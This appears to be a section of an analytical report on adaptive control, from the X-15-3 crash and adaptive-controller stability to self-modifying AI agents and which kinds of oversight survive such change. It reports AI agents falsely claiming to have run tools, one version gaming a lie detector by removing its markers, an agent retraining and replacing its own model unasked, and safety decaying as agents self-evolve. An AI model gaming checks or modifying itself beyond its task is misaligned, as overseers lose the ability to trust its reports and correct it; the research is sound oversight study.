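Major Michael Adams of the US Air Force piloted the X-15-3 on its last flight. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight almost second by second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*.

One minute after launch, the motor of an experiment in the right wingtip began arcing, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Warning lights came on for the flight computer and instruments. Adams rocked the wings in a planned manoeuvre but exceeded the specified angles, and the nose began to drift right. He had also switched the main attitude display to a precision mode that pilots used only occasionally. The evidence suggests he later responded to it as though it were in its normal mode.

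About three minutes into the flight, Adams took direct control of the small rockets that steer the aircraft in thin air. He was supposed to disengage the MH-96 when he did this but evidently forgot. Ground controllers had seen the flight data turn erratic and had acknowledged his report of the warning lights, but they kept telling him he was in good shape. Fifty-six seconds after taking direct control, he reported a spin.

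The aircraft came out of the spin after three turns, in an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began a sustained oscillation that drove the control surfaces back and forth to their limits at 26 degrees a second, their top speed. The tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so when controlling one used up all their movement, none was left for the other. The aircraft broke up seventeen seconds after the oscillation began, and Adams was killed.

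Investigators differ over how much of this to attribute to the controller. In NASA's 1971 account, the loss of damping let the aircraft's existing motions continue until they exceeded its strength. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the oscillating control surfaces themselves produced the destructive loads, and that disengaging the MH-96 would probably have prevented this. But they trace the start of the trouble to the wingtip experiment, which nobody had tested for flight conditions, and think Adams would very likely have survived if ground control had aborted the mission. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) likewise describes a combination of electrical, instrument and control failures that affected both the aircraft and the pilot's decisions.

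Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, asked how the controller and aircraft might have interacted to cause the crash, and whether a modern adaptive controller would have coped. In the 2008 version of their study, they had no recorded data from the flight, so they took the sequence of events from a history based on the radio transcript. They then simulated the aircraft with the MH-96 and represented the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and spun. With their own controller in place of the MH-96, the simulated aircraft completed the flight despite the same failure.

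This is good evidence that such a failure could have caused the crash, but much weaker evidence that it did. The simulation reproduced neither the excessive wing-rocking nor the recovery from the spin. The new controller's equations include a term for the loss of a control surface's effectiveness, so the simulation tested it on the kind of failure its designers had in mind. Dydek and colleagues claim that with modern controllers all of the X-15's roughly 200 flights would have ended safely. One simulated failure can't establish that, and a better controller wouldn't have corrected a misread display.

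Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call the crash the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. Few aircraft had flown with such controllers, so this doesn't show how safe they are. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, write that the adaptive controllers NASA tested were experimental systems or prototypes.

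### Stability proofs and the parts they left out

The MH-96 had no mathematical proof of stability. By 1980, control theorists had proved that other adaptive controllers would remain stable whatever the values of the quantities the designer didn't know. In 1985 Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein showed that several of these controllers could still become unstable, because the proofs assumed a machine simpler than any real one.

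Their best-known example starts with a machine whose output y responds to a control signal u according to

dy/dt = −y + 2u

If the controller sets u = −ky, then dy/dt = −(1 + 2k)y, and any disturbance dies away. A larger gain k makes it die away faster, so in this model no positive gain is too high. The controller also receives commands, and the designer wants the output to follow them in a particular way. Let e be the difference between the actual output and the desired one. The update rule for the gain is

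dk/dt = γey

where γ sets the speed of adaptation. The ideal gain for the response that Rohrs and colleagues chose is 1.

A real machine has parts that respond quickly but not instantly, such as the motor that moves a control surface. Rohrs and colleagues added a small lag of this sort, which settles within about half a second. The machine with the lag is stable only if

31 × 259 > 229 + 458k

which means that k must be below about 17. The ideal gain is well within the safe range, but the update rule contains nothing to stop k from leaving it.

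A ripple in the measurements is enough to push the gain k out of its stable range. The ripple appears in y and in e, which is calculated from y. The update rule multiplies y by e, and a ripple multiplied by itself is never negative, so on average it raises the gain. The output can look satisfactory for a long time while k climbs past 10, but once k passes 17, the machine starts to oscillate violently. Rohrs and colleagues also produced instability with a rapidly oscillating command.

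The MH-96 checked for oscillation, but the controllers with proofs didn't, because this kind of oscillation couldn't happen in the model the proofs were based on.

Control theorists have since found several fixes. One is to stop adapting when the error is small enough to be noise. Another adds a term to the update rule that pushes the gains back once their overall size passes a limit, as in the controller that Dydek and colleagues designed for the X-15. In Rohrs's example, a limit of 10 would leave plenty of room for the ideal gain and keep k well away from 17. This is a simple case of limiting in advance what a system can become, as the capacity theorem does for learners.

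The X-15 redesign also deals with saturation. If the controller commands 40 degrees of tail movement and the tail can move only 30, the aircraft won't respond as the model predicts, and an ordinary update rule will adapt to the shortfall. The new controller calculates how much of the error comes from the tail's limit and adapts only to the rest. *L1 adaptive control* (2011) explains a different approach, which separates the speed of adaptation from the system's tolerance of modelling errors, so engineers can make adaptation fast without losing that tolerance.

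Each repair has its own assumptions. Choosing a safe limit for k requires knowing roughly how fast the neglected parts respond, and allowing for saturation requires knowing how far the tail can move. The stability result for the X-15 redesign, from Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky's *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, holds if the commands vary slowly enough. The analysis also assumes that the aircraft stays close to its planned path, which an aircraft in a spin does not.

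The redesigned update rule also assumes that the designer knows in which direction each control surface acts. It would therefore fail on Ashby's wrongly connected automatic pilot, whereas the homeostat's blind search needed no such knowledge. Designers of the later methods gave up some of that generality to obtain proofs, which are useful to an overseer who can check that the assumptions hold for a particular aircraft.

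### A language model that edits its own weights

No comparable proofs exist for large neural networks that change themselves, and few such networks are in use. *MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes deployed AI agents as still largely static, and *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) describes most humanoid robots the same way. The evidence therefore comes mainly from experiments.

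*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* explains how Jiajun Fan's team set up the November 2026 experiment in which a model with 27 billion weights edited itself. Each session began with a diagnosis of how the model was failing on practice maths problems. The model could then run up to 200 short programs that read or replaced weights. It could also run itself up to 20 times, to read its activations or to answer the same problems with and without an edit. The software blocked gradients, every standard training method, and some edits that might have been easy ways to raise the score, such as rescaling a whole block of weights.

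One of the team's reported edits weakened the internal direction that separated finished answers from unfinished ones. This 5% reduction in one early layer raised accuracy on the 490 unseen problems only from 57.2% to 58.3%. The gain of 6.6 points came from a later series of sessions, in which the model changed a setting that affects how long certain layers retain earlier text, raising it by the same amount in all of them.

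In that later series, the software tested each finished edit once on problems that the model couldn't see, and the model then decided whether to submit it. In the first eight sessions, the model withdrew five edits and submitted three. Two of those three were significantly better than the original, by 4.0 and 6.6 points.

The edits seem to have improved the model's ability to finish its answers more than its ability to do mathematics. An answer that reached the length limit counted as wrong, and on one problem the original model repeated a single sentence 549 times until it reached the limit. In a session with a shorter limit, 80% of the answers hit it, but 96% of the finished ones were correct. After the most successful edit, fewer answers hit the limit. This is still an improvement, and it requires no extra resources per answer.

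The researchers gave the same task to three smaller models from the same family. They also copied each model, overwrote part of one layer of the copy with random noise, and gave the model that copy to repair.

| Weights | Editing its own weights | Repairing a damaged copy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | Made no edit | Made no edit |
| 4 billion | Solved nothing in its own tests with the edits, and withdrew them | Still solved nothing |
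| 9 billion | Submitted an edit that cut accuracy from 47.5% to zero | Still solved nothing |
| 27 billion | Rose from 57.2% to 58.3% | Rose from zero to 33.0%, against 58.5% undamaged |

The 4-billion and 9-billion-parameter models mostly added random noise to their weights. They could run only 20 tests, whereas Gan and Isola had thousands of noisy versions to choose from. The 27-billion model chose its edits from measurements of its activations and dropped the ones that failed. The 9-billion model submitted its edit even though it had failed, so the smaller models showed worse judgement as well as worse technique.

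Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale, but the largest model improved itself only after the researchers shortened its length limit, which made each test quicker and allowed it to run fifteen tests instead of five. With the same limit as the other models, it hadn't improved itself either, although it detected that its edit was bad and withdrew it. The repair task is better evidence, because all four models had the same limit and only the largest made any progress.

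The repair also shows how a self-edit can include harmful changes that the model doesn't detect. The model correctly identified the damaged block, which held a weight 1,397 times larger than the typical one, and reduced its extreme values. It made the same kind of cut in 19 undamaged blocks. The copy scored 33.0% with all of these changes and 55.0% when the researchers applied only the change to the damaged block. The model had compared its edits with the broken copy, which scored zero, so the full set of changes looked like a success.

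Every session in these experiments started from the original weights, so the original model worked out the edit in the eighth session just as it had in the first, and no improved version ever edited itself. The reasoning that served as the update rule therefore stayed the same even as the weights changed. The experiments don't show whether an edited model would be better or worse at making the next edit, which is what matters most for recursive self-improvement.

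Fan's team had asked the model to change itself. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) describes controlled experiments in which a coding agent on a routine maintenance task retrained and replaced the model it ran on without being asked.

### Systems that change how they change

Two systems from 2025 come closer to changing the update rule. The first is SEAL ("self-adapting language models"), by Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues. Given a short passage, the model writes out facts that follow from it, adjusts its weights by gradient descent on those facts, and then answers questions without seeing the passage. The researchers scored the answers and trained the model to write more facts of the kind that had led to good scores.

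The model answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training on the passage alone and 47.0% after training on its own notes, slightly more than the 46.3% it reached with notes written by the much larger GPT-4.1. In another experiment, with a small set of visual puzzles, the model also chose some of its training settings, including the step size and the number of passes through the data. Its success rate rose from 20% to 72.5% after the researchers trained it to make these choices.

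The SEAL model selected part of its own update rule, but from options that people had written, and the method remained gradient descent. People also chose the scores. When the model learned several passages one after another, it did worse on the early ones, a familiar problem known as forgetting.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, by Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, is a coding agent built around a language model with frozen weights. Its tasks include editing its own program. The researchers wrote an outside program that keeps an archive of the versions that still work, chooses which to modify next, and scores the results on coding tests. Over 80 rounds, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults to repair, rose from 20% to 50%.

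Here the update rule includes the agent's own code, because each version writes its successor. To test whether this mattered, the researchers had the original agent make all the edits, so that improvements to the agent never carried over to the editor, and the gains were smaller. Zhang and several of the same researchers later reported in *Hyperagents* that their agents had improved the editing process itself, for example by adding a memory of earlier attempts, and that these improvements helped on new kinds of task.

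The Darwin Gödel Machine also defeated a test that guided it. Its agents sometimes claimed to have run software tools when they hadn't. In a separate experiment to reduce this, the researchers used markers in the agents' records to detect false claims. One version achieved a perfect score by removing the markers the detector relied on. The researchers were still counting detected false claims, but the count no longer showed whether the agent was making them. They discovered this by reading the code changes, and from the score alone they would have concluded that the problem was solved.

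### Safety in agents that learn from their work

Most of these experiments measured how well a system performed its tasks. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured what happened to safety as agents adapted. They use the word "misevolution" for harmful changes that nobody intended and no attacker caused. They write an agent's adaptation as

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

where θ stands for everything about the agent that can change, τ is the record of its latest task and r is the feedback. The agent's model, memory, tools and way of organizing its work are all part of θ. The function f, which is the update rule, has no prime because it stays the same.

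To study changes to the model, they tested systems that generate their own training tasks. In one, Absolute-Zero, a single model alternates between inventing coding problems and solving them. All the models trained on data they had generated became less safe on standard tests of harmful requests. The researchers also trained two of the Absolute-Zero models for 200 steps and checked them every ten steps. Safety declined gradually, so an overseer could not have found and reversed a single bad update. In another system, an agent that operates a computer avoided phishing sites at first but no longer did after training itself.

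SE-Agent fixes software and writes down strategies to use later, but its weights never change. Running on a very large model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, it originally refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. After three rounds of ordinary software repairs, Shao and colleagues gave it the strategies it had collected and repeated the test, and it refused only 54.4%. The share of requests that resulted in working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, fewer percentage points than refusals fell, because many of the attempts failed.

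An agent that only keeps notes isn't a self-modifying system in the sense used here. SE-Agent's refusals still fell by nearly half, even though its training contained no harmful examples and no instruction to be less careful. Deleting the notes would restore the original behaviour, a considerable advantage over a change to the weights, but somebody has to notice that the notes are the problem.

Other experiments looked at the lessons that agents draw from success. A customer service agent might find that refunds go with good ratings and begin to offer them to people who haven't asked. The researchers wrote 40 cases with such histories and gave them to seven leading models. Several models, including GPT-5, took the shortcut at the expense of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. Because the researchers wrote most of these histories themselves, the figure measures how readily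 models follow a misleading record more than how often agents will build up such a record on their own. Agents that made their own tools created and reused ones with potential security weaknesses in over 76% of cases.

These results don't show that adaptation always makes agents less safe. The systems had goals such as solving more coding problems, which didn't reward refusals. Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its refusals in the same way, so the cause is probably the neglect of safety during training rather than self-modification itself. However, Shao and colleagues point out that engineers who fine-tune a model can inspect the training data and add examples of safe behaviour. They have much less opportunity to do so when an agent generates its own data as it works.

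### Changes to the update rule itself

The systems differ in what they changed and in who controlled the rest.

| System | Changed in use | Stayed fixed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| MH-96 | Gains | Update rule, oscillation threshold | Flown on a research aircraft |
| Redesigned X-15 controller | Gains | Update rule, desired response | Simulated |
| Fan's self-editing model | Weights | The original model as editor, the scoring | Experimental |
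| SEAL | Weights, some training settings | Gradient descent, the scoring | Experimental |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code, including how it edits itself | Model weights, archive, the scoring | Experimental |
| Absolute-Zero | Weights | Update rule, the check on answers | Experimental |
| SE-Agent | Notes | Weights, the way it writes notes | Experimental |

Only SEAL and the Darwin Gödel Machine changed any part of their update rule, and only the Darwin Gödel Machine could write something its designers hadn't listed. Its changes are structural in Koch's classification. The researchers kept control of the criterion in both cases, although one version of the Darwin Gödel Machine bypassed it.

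There is fairly good evidence that such changes make a system more capable, because the comparison with a fixed editor isolates their effect. There is hardly any evidence about how they affect safety. The main results for both systems are task scores, which can't show whether people would find a later version harder to correct. That risk was central to the third view, and these experiments neither confirm it nor give reason to dismiss it.

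Nearly all the recorded harm happened under fixed update rules. The MH-96's rule was the same on its last flight as on the successful flights before it, and SE-Agent's refusal rate fell sharply while its weights were frozen. An overseer who worried only about systems that rewrite their update rules would have missed both failures. But there is little record of harm from those systems partly because nobody has put one that freely rewrites its rule into wide use.

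The survey of humanoid robots shows where the next step might come. Nguyen and colleagues describe a robot that updates itself from experience in one loop, while a slower loop adjusts the way it updates:

s′ = E(s, e, θ)  and  θ′ = F(θ, e)

Here s is the robot's state, e is its experience and θ holds the settings of the update rule E. F is a fixed rule for changing those settings, so Ashby's argument applies to this scheme as it does to every other. Most of the updates the survey describes belong to the first loop. Developers increasingly put them in small, removable modules and leave the main weights unchanged. The survey found no existing system that explicitly prevents an update from removing an ability that safety depends on.

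The X-15 programme is one precedent for changing an update rule with some care. Its engineers revised the MH-96's rule on the ground and tested the new versions on a full-size simulator, with the real electronics connected, before a pilot flew with them. They had found early on in the simulator that large commands at high gain could require the control surfaces to move faster than they were able to. The engineers reduced the problem and judged the result good enough to fly, a judgement that held for almost six years.

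## Which kinds of oversight depend on rules staying fixed

Simulator tests were a useful guide to the MH-96 because only its gains changed in flight, and engineers retested the controller when they revised its update rule. Other forms of oversight depend on different things staying the same. A bank's spending limit, for example, works on an agent whatever update rule the agent uses. The table lists six forms of oversight and whether each would be undermined by a change to a system's weights, its update rule, or its criterion for accepting changes.

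| Form of oversight | What must stay constant | Changes that undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Behaviour, within a known margin | Weights at once; update rule and criterion later |
| Monitors fitted to past behaviour | What normal behaviour looks like | Weights, if habits change |
| Probes of internal activity | How the network represents what the probe detects | Weights, if they change enough; a criterion that includes the probe's output |
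| Outside limits on permissions | The limits, and what each permission makes possible | None directly, unless the system can edit the limits |
| Rollback and shutdown | A complete saved copy, a working switch and someone to use it | None directly, unless the system can reach the copy or the switch |
| Correction by retraining | How the system responds to training | Weights, update rule or criterion |

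### Tests before release

A test before release measures how a system behaves with its weights at the time. If the weights stay frozen, the result still describes the system later, at least for inputs and notes like those in the test. A change to the weights can make the result wrong immediately. A change to the update rule or the criterion doesn't alter the system's current answers, so the result is still correct, but it becomes less reliable for predicting how the system will behave later.

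The best evidence on how test results go out of date comes from fine-tuning, in which people train a finished model further for their own purposes. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, note that fine-tuning can remove a model's safety features even when the training data contain nothing harmful. They think most well-meaning developers don't realise this. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents tools for checking and repairing fine-tuned models, cites studies that found the same effect in several families of open models.

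An ordinary quality check can miss a loss of safety after fine-tuning. *SPQR* (2025) is a benchmark that scores a model's safety, how well it follows prompts, and the quality of its output. After benign fine-tuning, the prompt-following and quality scores often stayed level or improved even though harmful output returned.

People chose the training data in these studies, so the results don't show what a self-modifying system would do to itself. They are still relevant because a system that keeps any change that improves its task score also changes its weights without regard to safety.

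Repeating the safety test after each change is only a partial solution. Fraser and colleagues found that results varied surprisingly even with trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up. Results also depend on the test. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), a Llama model trained on school maths problems became less harmful than the original on one benchmark and more harmful on another. A reliable retest therefore requires several benchmarks and repeated runs, and the system may keep changing during testing.

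### A test result that is ten changes old

Suppose a full safety test takes five days and the system changes itself every twelve hours. The testers work on a copy, so when they report, the system in use is ten changes ahead of the version they tested. Even if they start the next test immediately, they won't have new results for another five days, and by then the system will be twenty changes ahead of the version in the first report.

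How much this matters depends on how much damage each change can do. If no change can raise the failure rate by more than 0.01 percentage points, ten changes can raise it by at most 0.1. In general,

failure rate in use ≤ measured rate + δ × n

where δ is the most that one change can add and n is the number of changes since the testers took their copy. If they measured a failure rate of 0.3%, the rate is at most 0.4% when they report and at most 0.5% five days later (leaving sampling error aside). If 0.5% is the highest rate anyone will accept, the result expires ten days after the testers took their copy. If nobody can put a limit on δ, the result may be wrong after the first change, four and a half days before the testers report it.

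Such a limit is hard to establish. Detecting a rise from 0.30% to 0.31% with reasonable confidence would take about 4.8 million test cases for each version. The limit therefore has to come largely from knowledge of how the system changes, but even small changes can have large effects. As SE-Agent collected strategies from ordinary software repairs, the share of harmful requests it answered with working code rose by an average of nearly seven percentage points a round, more than 600 times the limit in the example.

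Overseers who know the update rule is fixed can try to work out δ once and keep using it. If the system can rewrite the rule, both δ and the twelve-hour interval may change, so the expiry date is no longer reliable.

Chin and colleagues treat this as a problem of variety in time. A powerful heating system still fails if it measures the room's temperature only once a year, and a government elected for several years can lose touch with voters whose opinions shift every week. In both cases, the regulator responds only at intervals to something that changes continuously. Nguyen and colleagues address the same concern in their scheme for self-improving robots, which penalizes a robot for changing faster than anyone can verify the changes. They also want evaluators to track how a robot changes over time, including whether it becomes less safe, instead of testing one version. An overseer who can't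 test faster can slow the system down. If the system changed only every five days, the testers' report would be one change out of date.

### The argument against one-off audits

*The CASE Framework* repeats a broader argument that a one-off audit is the wrong type of oversight for AI agents. It cites Janssen's *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), a technical report on what records of an agent's actions can prove. Janssen argues from Ashby's law that an audit can't be the only form of oversight, because an audit happens once, while agents that choose their own steps keep producing new behaviour. Janssen calls this "an application, not an information-theoretic proof" and grades the claim as a "defensible inference, contestable". *The CASE Framework* omits the grade, although it describes earlier uses of the law in AI governance as qualitative.

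Suppose an agent will carry out ten tasks, and each task can raise any one of four problems, each needing a different response. There are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible series of problems. An auditor who approves the agent beforehand and then leaves has made the same response to all of them. Because that response doesn't depend on which problems arise, by Ashby's law it can't reduce the variety of outcomes. A supervisor who chooses among four responses at every task has 4¹⁰ possible series of responses, which is enough to deal with every series of problems.

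The conclusion holds only if each problem needs its own response. If the auditor approves the agent on condition that the bank limits each order to £300, no series of problems can lead to a larger order. The auditor acts once, and the limit keeps working. So the argument is sound against an audit that is the only safeguard, but not against a single audit of a system that includes good safeguards.

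It is also not specific to self-modification, because an agent with frozen weights can meet the same ten tasks and the same four problems. Self-modification adds the possibility that the auditor's evidence about the agent will go out of date.

*The CASE Framework* tries to turn the law into a condition that companies can check. It writes

H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O)

where H(A) is the uncertainty in the agents' behaviour and H(O) is the variety of the oversight system. The right-hand side is the information that A and O share, which can never exceed H(O). Every overseer therefore meets the condition, including one who does nothing at all. In that case H(O) is zero, H(A|O) equals H(A), and the condition reads 0 ≥ 0. A condition that nobody can fail can't support the paper's claim that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially".

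Its next formula can fail, but it asks for too much:

V(human) × G ≥ V(agents)

G is the factor by which tools such as automatic sorting and summaries multiply what people can handle. The paper recommends that companies block deployment whenever the left side is smaller. In the bakery with four forecasting rules, the formula would require tools that quadruple the manager's capacity, even though the manager could already correct every surplus without them.

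The paper's formulas are weaker than its practical point, which is that when a company makes agents easy to deploy, their number can grow faster than the company's capacity to supervise them. Ten agents form 45 pairs that might interact, and a hundred form 4,950. Someone has to find out which of those pairs need supervision, even though not all of them do.

### Monitors and records

Some monitors that watch a system in use learn what is normal from past records. In the bakery, such a monitor might learn that the agent orders 40 to 60 sacks every Monday and flag anything else. If the agent changes its weights and starts ordering 100 sacks every second Monday, the monitor raises an alarm over a harmless change. Refitting the monitor to recent orders stops the alarms, but it also makes any other recent change count as normal. The manager should therefore keep the original records for comparison,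 as the FDA recommends for medical devices that change under a plan.

A monitor that measures the harm itself depends much less on the rules staying fixed. An alarm that sounds when the storeroom is 90% full works for any ordering rule. Such a monitor is harder to build when harmful actions look like ordinary ones. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026) summarises interviews with 25 experts for a report by the UK AI Security Institute. It describes watching actions alone as a baseline for tasks where harmful actions are obviously incriminating, but not as sufficient by itself.

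Overseers can learn more from a model's written reasoning and from the notes it keeps. Taylor lists continued weight updates between periods of use among the developments that could undermine this, because people can read notes far more easily than weights. The institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that make frontier models monitorable are weakening. This is happening without any self-modification.

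Records of actions can also leave out what an overseer needs. Janssen describes a company with two agents, one allowed to read confidential documents about a deal and the other allowed to send messages to a trading desk. Each action is permitted, but it would be a breach if information from the documents reached the desk. A list of actions can't show whether that happened, so the record also has to include what kind of information each agent handled and whether any message to the desk was derived from the documents. Janssen has planned an experiment in which three panels of experts would try to answer such questions from records with different amounts of detail.

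Janssen's requirement is about events, so it applies whatever rules the agents follow. However, as Janssen acknowledges, these records don't capture a model's internal state. If an agent updates its weights on what it reads, the company also needs a record of what the agent learned from, since a document may affect a later message by changing the weights.

### Probes that read a network's activity

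A *linear probe* is a classifier that takes a network's activations as input. To build one, researchers record the activations for a few hundred requests labelled safe or unsafe, then find the weighted sum of those activations that best separates the two groups. The probe's own weights stay fixed, so it works only while the network represents unsafe requests in roughly the same way.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested how well probes work after a model is trained further. Tsatsos trained a probe on each of four base models, which are models not yet trained as chatbots. Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model: the developer's chatbot and a reasoning model trained on 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger model.

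Training had rotated the internal direction from the average safe request to the average unsafe one by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes still worked about as well as before. On the base models, a probe scored a randomly chosen unsafe request higher than a randomly chosen safe one 88% to 93% of the time. On the successors, this figure changed by −1.1 to +2.7 percentage points. On a set of requests the probes had never seen, it changed by −1.5 to +5.3 points.

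Geometry partly explains this. Under simple assumptions, a probe whose direction is wrong by an angle θ keeps cos θ of the separation between safe and unsafe requests, or 87% at 30 degrees. In every family of reasoning models, the probes kept more than cos θ, between 88% and 98%, probably because a probe's score doesn't change when activations move at right angles to the direction it measures. The size of the rotation also predicted each probe's performance poorly, so an overseer should test the probe on the new version as well as measure how far the activations have moved.

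The probes' alarm threshold was less dependable. At the default threshold, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. Thresholds also didn't carry over between sets of requests. One that caught 90% of the unsafe requests in the first set caught only 19% to 34% in the second. Anyone who reuses a probe on a new version of a model therefore has to reset its threshold using fresh examples from that version.

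This is encouraging for overseers of systems that change their weights, but the study covered training that human developers had designed, in four families built on two series of models. It didn't follow a system through hundreds of changes that the system chose. Tsatsos also cites research showing that some training methods give a model a distinct mechanism for refusing requests, so a probe that still works after one kind of training may not work after another.

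A new update rule affects a probe only once it changes the weights, but a new criterion can undermine a probe by including its output. Training then acts on that output as well as on the property it is supposed to indicate, so the probe is no longer an independent check. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) studies models trained against probes for harmfulness or dishonesty. After training, the researchers fitted new probes to see whether these could still detect the property. An overseer should do the same whenever a probe has influenced training.

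### Limits, saved copies and off-switches

Limits on permissions can work from outside the system. *The CASE Framework* puts caps on spending and computing time at a gateway, a program that every request for a tool or data must pass through, instead of writing them into the agent's instructions. If the bakery's bank refuses any order above £300, the limit holds whichever weights, update rule or criterion led to the order. The gateway must stay as the overseer left it, so the agent shouldn't be able to edit it.

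What a permission lets a system do must also stay roughly the same, which is easier to overlook. Permission to run programs poses little risk when a system writes faulty code, but more once it programs well. Overseers should therefore review a system's permissions when its abilities grow, even if nobody has changed the gateway.

Another advantage of controls that operate during use is that they can observe an agent's actions and create protected records of them at the same time. *Auditable Agents* (2026) points out that before release, people can inspect an agent's code and settings but not what it will do. The paper concludes that a thorough audit needs evidence from before, during and after use.

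Rollback restores a saved copy, which has to include everything that changed. Restoring SE-Agent's weights would not have helped, because its refusals fell when its notes changed. *The CASE Framework* recommends saving an agent's code, prompts, policies and tool permissions together as one version. For a self-modifying system, the copy should also include the update rule and the criterion. Even a complete copy may not fix the problem permanently, since the old update rule could reproduce it if the system meets similar inputs.

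The overseer also has to decide which copy to restore, which is hard when safety declines gradually, as it did in the Absolute-Zero models. And restoring a copy doesn't undo what the system has already done. *The CASE Framework* proposes compensating actions for this, which in the bakery might mean returning flour the agent should not have ordered.

Shutdown depends even less on the system's rules, but it does depend on people. Disengaging the MH-96 would probably have prevented the oscillation that broke up the X-15-3, but it stayed engaged. Chin and colleagues call what a system can do its *intrinsic variety* and what it will actually do its *effective variety*, and they say Ashby's law is about effective variety. Their examples include the Swiss air force, which in 2014 operated only during business hours, so France and Italy had to respond to an incident outside those hours.

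An off-switch gives an overseer two responses, stopping the system or letting it run, but only the second is available when nobody is watching. *The CASE Framework*, drawing on experience of running agents in large companies, reports that emergency controls stayed useful only when staff practised using them. It recommends testing kill switches every quarter and recording how long it takes to use them.

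### Correction by retraining

All three kinds of change can interfere with retraining. Changes to the weights can leave a network less able to learn. If corrections go through the system's own learning, as they did with the delivery robot, a new update rule can weaken them and a new criterion can lead the system to reject them. Engineers who control the weights can avoid the last two problems for a time by stopping the system and training it with their own procedure. But when they restart it, the system goes back to its own rule and criterion and may discard a correction that lowers its score.

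A correction also has to survive later changes. Models refuse harmful requests largely because of earlier training, and in the fine-tuning studies, harmless later training partly undid its effect. This could affect many models, since *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 labelled derivatives of just four small open models. It proposes a patch that people can apply after fine-tuning without training the model again, but does not claim perfect recovery. *SafeTune* includes methods for protecting safety during fine-tuning and for restoring it afterwards.

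Repairs like these are easiest to rely on when the weights stay fixed afterwards. If the system changes every twelve hours, the overseer must keep checking that the repair still works, with the same delays as any other test. It may be better to make the corrected behaviour part of the criterion, for example by rejecting any change that lowers the refusal rate for harmful requests below 99%. This works only if the system cannot edit that requirement and the refusal test is quick enough to run before each change takes effect.
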